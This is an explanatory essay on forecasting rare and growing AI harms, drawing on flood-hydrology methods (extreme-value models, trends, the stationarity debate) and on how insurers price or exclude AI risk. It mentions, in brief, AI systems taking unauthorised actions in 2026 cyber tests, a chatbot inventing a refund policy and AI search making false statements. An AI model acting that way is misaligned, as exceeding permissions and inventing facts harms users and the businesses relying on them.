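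Part of the gap comes from averaging doubling times instead of growth rates. The quantity doubles six times in one case and three times in the other, and the average of 4.5 doublings gives 23-fold growth. The rest comes from compounding, because fast growth adds more to the average than slow growth takes away. If the yearly log growth rate follows a normal distribution with mean g and standard deviation s, the average growth factor over T years is

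average growth factor = exp(gT + s²T²/2)

The second term grows with the square of the horizon. In the example with two doubling times, average growth after one year is 5.4-fold, compared with 4-fold at the mean doubling time. After four years, it is 2,080-fold, compared with 256-fold. This range of doubling times is realistic, since the UK AI Security Institute's successive estimates for cyber tasks were 8 and 4.7 months.

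Uncertainty about the growth rate affects the expected number of events more than the probability of at least one. Suppose the rate of the 1% event grows by either 20% or 60% a year, with equal probability, instead of by 40% for certain. The expected number over ten years rises from 0.83 to 1.30, but the probability of at least one event rises only from 56% to 57%, because it cannot exceed 100%. An insurer that pays for every event needs the expected number, while someone trying to prevent even one needs the probability.

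### Errors that groups share

Suppose that there are 20 kinds of harm, each with a 5% chance of a disastrous year. If they are independent, five or more have a disastrous year together about once in 390 years. Now suppose that in one year out of ten, a common cause such as a flaw in a widely used model raises each harm's chance to 32%, and that the chance is 2% in other years. Each harm's average chance is still 5%, but the joint outcomes change:

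| Outcome in one year (illustrative) | Independent harms | Common cause |
|---|---|---|
| No harm has a disastrous year | 36% | 60% |
| At least one does | 64% | 40% |
| Five or more do | 0.26% | 8.2% |

The common cause makes a very bad year about 32 times as likely, but it also makes calm years more likely. The probability of three calm years in a row rises from 5% to 22%, so a calm record is weaker evidence of safety. Forecast errors can also have a common cause. If a forecaster underestimates how fast people will adopt AI, the forecasts for all 20 harms will probably be too low.

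*Nonstationary weather and water extremes* (Slater, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a review of research on floods, droughts, heat and storms, cites evidence that estimates of crop losses can be too low by a factor of three if they ignore correlation between regions. For example, crops failed at the same time in Russia, south-western China and south-western Australia before grain prices spiked in 2011–12.

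The AI market is similarly concentrated. Trout and colleagues report that three companies provide the models for over 80% of deployments, so one defect could affect thousands of insured businesses. They add that the damage could stay limited because each company offers several families of models that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup from another provider. Market share alone therefore doesn't determine how correlated losses will be.

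### Extreme-value models with a trend

Hydrologists have long estimated the probability of floods larger than any on record. They often fit the generalised extreme value distribution to the largest value in each year:

probability that the yearly maximum stays below x = exp(−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

The location μ shifts the whole distribution, the scale σ determines its spread, and the shape ξ determines how heavy its upper tail is. A negative ξ implies an upper limit, while a positive ξ leaves very large values possible. At ξ = 0, the bracketed expression and its exponent become exp(−(x − μ)/σ).

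The T-year return level is the value that the yearly maximum exceeds with probability 1/T in a given year:

return level = μ + (σ/ξ) × [(−ln(1 − 1/T))^(−ξ) − 1]

The simplest way to include a trend is to let the location parameter change over time, so that μ(t) = μ₀ + μ₁t. Every return level then rises by μ₁ a year, and the maximum exceeds any fixed level more often. How much more often depends on the shape parameter. The table shows how often the maximum exceeds an old 100-year level after the location rises by one scale unit.

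| Shape ξ (illustrative) | Old 100-year level | New return period of that level |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | μ + 3.0σ | 14 years |
| 0 | μ + 4.6σ | 37 years |
| 0.2 | μ + 7.5σ | 66 years |

A shift of the whole distribution changes the estimate of rare, severe outcomes most when the tail is short, because the most severe outcomes in a heavy tail lie so far out that the same shift makes less difference.

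Slater and colleagues show such a trend in 130 years of data from the River Ouse in northern England. They fit a gamma distribution whose mean and spread change over time, and it fits better than versions with constant parameters by the same criterion Epoch used to test for a bend in its capabilities index. The estimated 50-year flood rose from 0.123 cubic metres per second per square kilometre in 1900 to 0.183 in 2018, an increase of 49%.

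Trends in extremes can differ between regions. The review cites a global study of 20-year floods since the 1970s, which found mostly increases in temperate climates but mostly decreases in cold, polar, arid and tropical ones. An engineer who applied a single global trend would get the direction of change wrong in many places. Extremes can also change faster than averages. The hottest temperature of the year rose by 0.25°C a decade between 1986 and 2015, faster than the yearly mean.

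AI incident records list individual events rather than yearly maxima, so a model of events above a threshold suits them better. Shell and Lancaster University's *Return values* (2019), a set of slides on estimating return levels, combines the number of events in a year with the distribution of their sizes. If the number of events above a threshold ψ follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ, the formula becomes

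probability that the year's largest event exceeds x = 1 − exp(−λ × [1 + ξ(x − ψ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

The frequency and severity of incidents can change in opposite directions. Suppose losses above a threshold follow a generalized Pareto distribution with shape parameter ξ, and call a loss severe if it exceeds the threshold by more than 50 times the scale parameter. About 1 in 680 losses above the threshold is severe when ξ = 0.5, and about 1 in 170 when ξ = 0.7. If ξ rose from 0.5 to 0.7 while incidents became half as frequent, severe losses would still become about twice as frequent.

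Trout and colleagues fear a change of this kind. Their figures show fewer incidents per unit of AI use, but they see signs that the largest losses are growing. Their examples range from an airline chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to wrongful death suits, and include a lawsuit alleging that false statements in Google's AI search cost a solar company contracts worth tens of millions of dollars.

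Such examples are weak evidence of a heavier tail, because the largest loss tends to grow with the number of incidents. With a heavy tail, the largest loss grows roughly in proportion to the number of incidents raised to the power ξ. Trout and colleagues' index of incidents almost quadrupled between 2023 and 2025. With ξ = 0.5, that increase would almost double the typical largest loss even if the distribution of losses stayed the same.

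### The dispute over stationarity

In *Stationarity is dead*, Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2008) argue that water planners can no longer assume that rivers fluctuate within an unchanging range, because that assumption conflicts with what scientists know about climate change. At the time, the world was spending more than half a trillion dollars a year on water infrastructure, much of it built to last for decades. According to *Rapid evidence assessment of non-stationarity in sources of UK flooding*, a British government report, standard British estimates of extreme rainfall, river flows, waves and storm surges still assume stationarity, and only estimates of mean sea level routinely include a trend.

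Other hydrologists replied that fitted trends can add more error than they remove. *Stationarity is undead* (2015), by Serinaldi and Kilsby, reviews models whose parameters change over time and finds that their extra complexity adds to the uncertainty from small samples, which can cancel their benefit. It recommends keeping stationary models for practical design, with wider uncertainty ranges to allow for similarity between neighbouring years.

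Including a trend improves a forecast on average only if the true growth rate exceeds the standard error of its estimate. Leaving the trend out causes an error equal to the true log growth rate times the distance from the middle of the data to the forecast year, while including it causes a typical error equal to the standard error times the same distance. For ten yearly counts that average five events, the threshold is growth of about 5% a year. It is about 12% for an average of one event and about 1% for an average of 100.

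Large floods on the Ouse grew by only about 0.3% a year, which helps explain the hydrologists' caution. Reported AI incidents have grown by 40% or more a year, so leaving out their trend would usually be the larger mistake. But a newly recorded harm may have only four years of counts. If those counts average five events a year, the threshold rises to about 22% a year, and the calculation still assumes growth will continue at the same rate.

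Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2015), in *Climate is changing, everything is flowing, stationarity is immortal*, propose a different test. They would let a parameter change over time only if its path is known, for example from records of urban growth in a river basin. Otherwise they would treat it as random in a stationary model. By this standard, a forecaster could include measured counts of miles driven or conversations held in a model of AI harm, but should not simply extend an unexplained time trend. Slater and colleagues similarly want a plausible, predictable cause before using a changing model. This may be too strict for AI. Growing use is a plausible cause of more incidents, and although no one can reliably predict that growth for ten years, treating use as constant would be worse.

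The timing of an analysis can also distort the trend. Griffin, Vesuviano and Stewart (2019), in *Have trends changed over time?*, note that severe floods in 2009 and 2015 drew attention in Britain to analyses that include trends. If researchers fit a trend because the latest years were extreme, the estimated slope will tend to be too steep. The same applies when people start modelling an AI harm after a cluster of cases.

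Pooling data from many places can reduce uncertainty. *Recommendations for future research and practice on non-stationarity in UK flooding*, the companion to the British report, calls for a practical method that improves on single-site estimates. It also recommends that analysts consider how floods cluster, as well as the largest flood each year. Slater and colleagues warn that pooling cannot make up for a short period of observation. Data from a hundred rivers during the same wet decades give no information about dry ones. Similarly, data on 20 kinds of AI harm from the same three years cannot show what happens to any of them once adoption slows.

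### When extending the trend exaggerates the risk

A falling rate per exposure can offset growth in use, and growth can also stop or reverse. The table shows the 1% event on five possible paths.

| Path of the event's rate (illustrative) | Probability within ten years |
|---|---|
| Stays at 1% a year | 9.5% |
| Grows by 40% a year throughout | 56% |
| Grows by 40% a year for three years, then levels off | 22% |
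| Grows by 40% a year for three years, then returns to 1% | 11% |
| Use grows by 40% a year, but the rate per exposure falls by 40% a year | 4.6% |

After a temporary surge, the constant-rate estimate of 9.5% is far more accurate than the estimate from extending the trend. On the last path, the event's rate falls by 16% a year (1.4 × 0.6 = 0.84), so even the constant-rate estimate is too high.

In hydrology, *Risks from dismissing stationarity* points to long instrumental and natural records in which local trends appear throughout but do not continue in one direction. A 30-year rise may be a brief departure in a 100-year record. AI trends can reverse much sooner, as the trend in the estimated number of inadequate chatbot responses about self-harm did in mid-2025.

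A forecaster who can't tell which path will occur can average the estimates for each, weighted by how likely each path is. If continued growth and a temporary surge are equally likely, the ten-year probability is the average of 56% and 11%, or about 34%. The result depends heavily on the weights, but stating them makes the main uncertainty explicit.

### How insurers respond

Insurers can reprice most policies every year, so they avoid much of the error in a ten-year forecast. But they still estimate current claims from old ones. If claims grow by 40% a year, a premium equal to the average of the previous three years' claims covers 53% of next year's. Any delay in reporting claims makes the shortfall larger.

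Many insurers have responded by excluding the risk. Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes standard policy forms that insurers can adopt. According to PropertyCasualty360 (2025), ISO filed new exclusions for general liability policies in several US states, with a proposed start date of 1 January 2026. One of them, ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), numbered CG 40 48, removes cover for "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation, when it arises from generative AI. Fenwick, a law firm, describes a broader exclusion that also applies to bodily injury and property damage.

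The forms don't estimate how likely such losses are. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, from an association of insurance agents, quotes Verisk as saying that insurers can use the forms to "generally exclude this emerging exposure". An insurer might use them because it fears a heavy tail, or because its old policies never mentioned AI and it wants to avoid disputes over what they cover. The exclusions are therefore poor evidence of how likely insurers think a catastrophe is.

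Insurers had moved from discussing AI exclusions to using them by 2026, according to *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*. Trout and colleagues report that W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance are among the companies that have filed their own exclusions, and that US regulators have approved over 80% of such forms. But they estimate that in March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that neither mention AI nor charge for it, which in effect leaves the trend out of those policies' prices.

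Some insurers sell explicit AI cover, with limits of up to $50 million. Low limits cap the loss from any one customer, and excluding failures at the companies that supply the underlying models removes one of the main causes of simultaneous claims. Trout and colleagues call these tools blunt but effective. They expect private insurers to provide almost no cover for disasters that cost more than $50 billion.

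Their own proposal for pricing multiplies several factors:

premium = severity × probability × exposure × system specifications × sector × accumulation loading / (1 − profit margin)

Ideally, exposure would be measured by the customer's AI use, so the premium would follow growth in use that revenue or headcount doesn't reflect. Trout and colleagues consider the accumulation loading, an extra charge for losses that hit many customers at once, the most uncertain part of the formula. The formula has no separate term for uncertain growth. The lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risks and would benefit from a larger market.

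They suggest estimating the probability by repeatedly testing the customer's current system, since claims data will quickly go out of date. Climate researchers similarly pool many simulated seasons to study extremes that short records don't contain. Slater and colleagues caution that this works only if the simulations are independent, stable and realistic. AI tests may not meet that standard, because the rate of unauthorised actions in the 2026 cyber tests depended heavily on the test conditions.

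Trout and colleagues are encouraged by nuclear power, where insurers priced the risk of accidents accurately by the 1970s despite having very little data, probably in part because of detailed inspections. But they estimate that the cycle of development, deployment and learning takes about 50 years for nuclear plants and eight months for AI agents, so an inspection of an AI agent goes out of date much sooner.

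They also want risk modellers to estimate 1-in-100-year and 1-in-250-year AI losses, as they do for cyberattacks. These return levels are easy to misread when the rate is changing. A 1-in-250-year loss has a 0.4% probability in the current year. If the rate of such losses grew by 40% a year, insurers should expect one within about 13 years.
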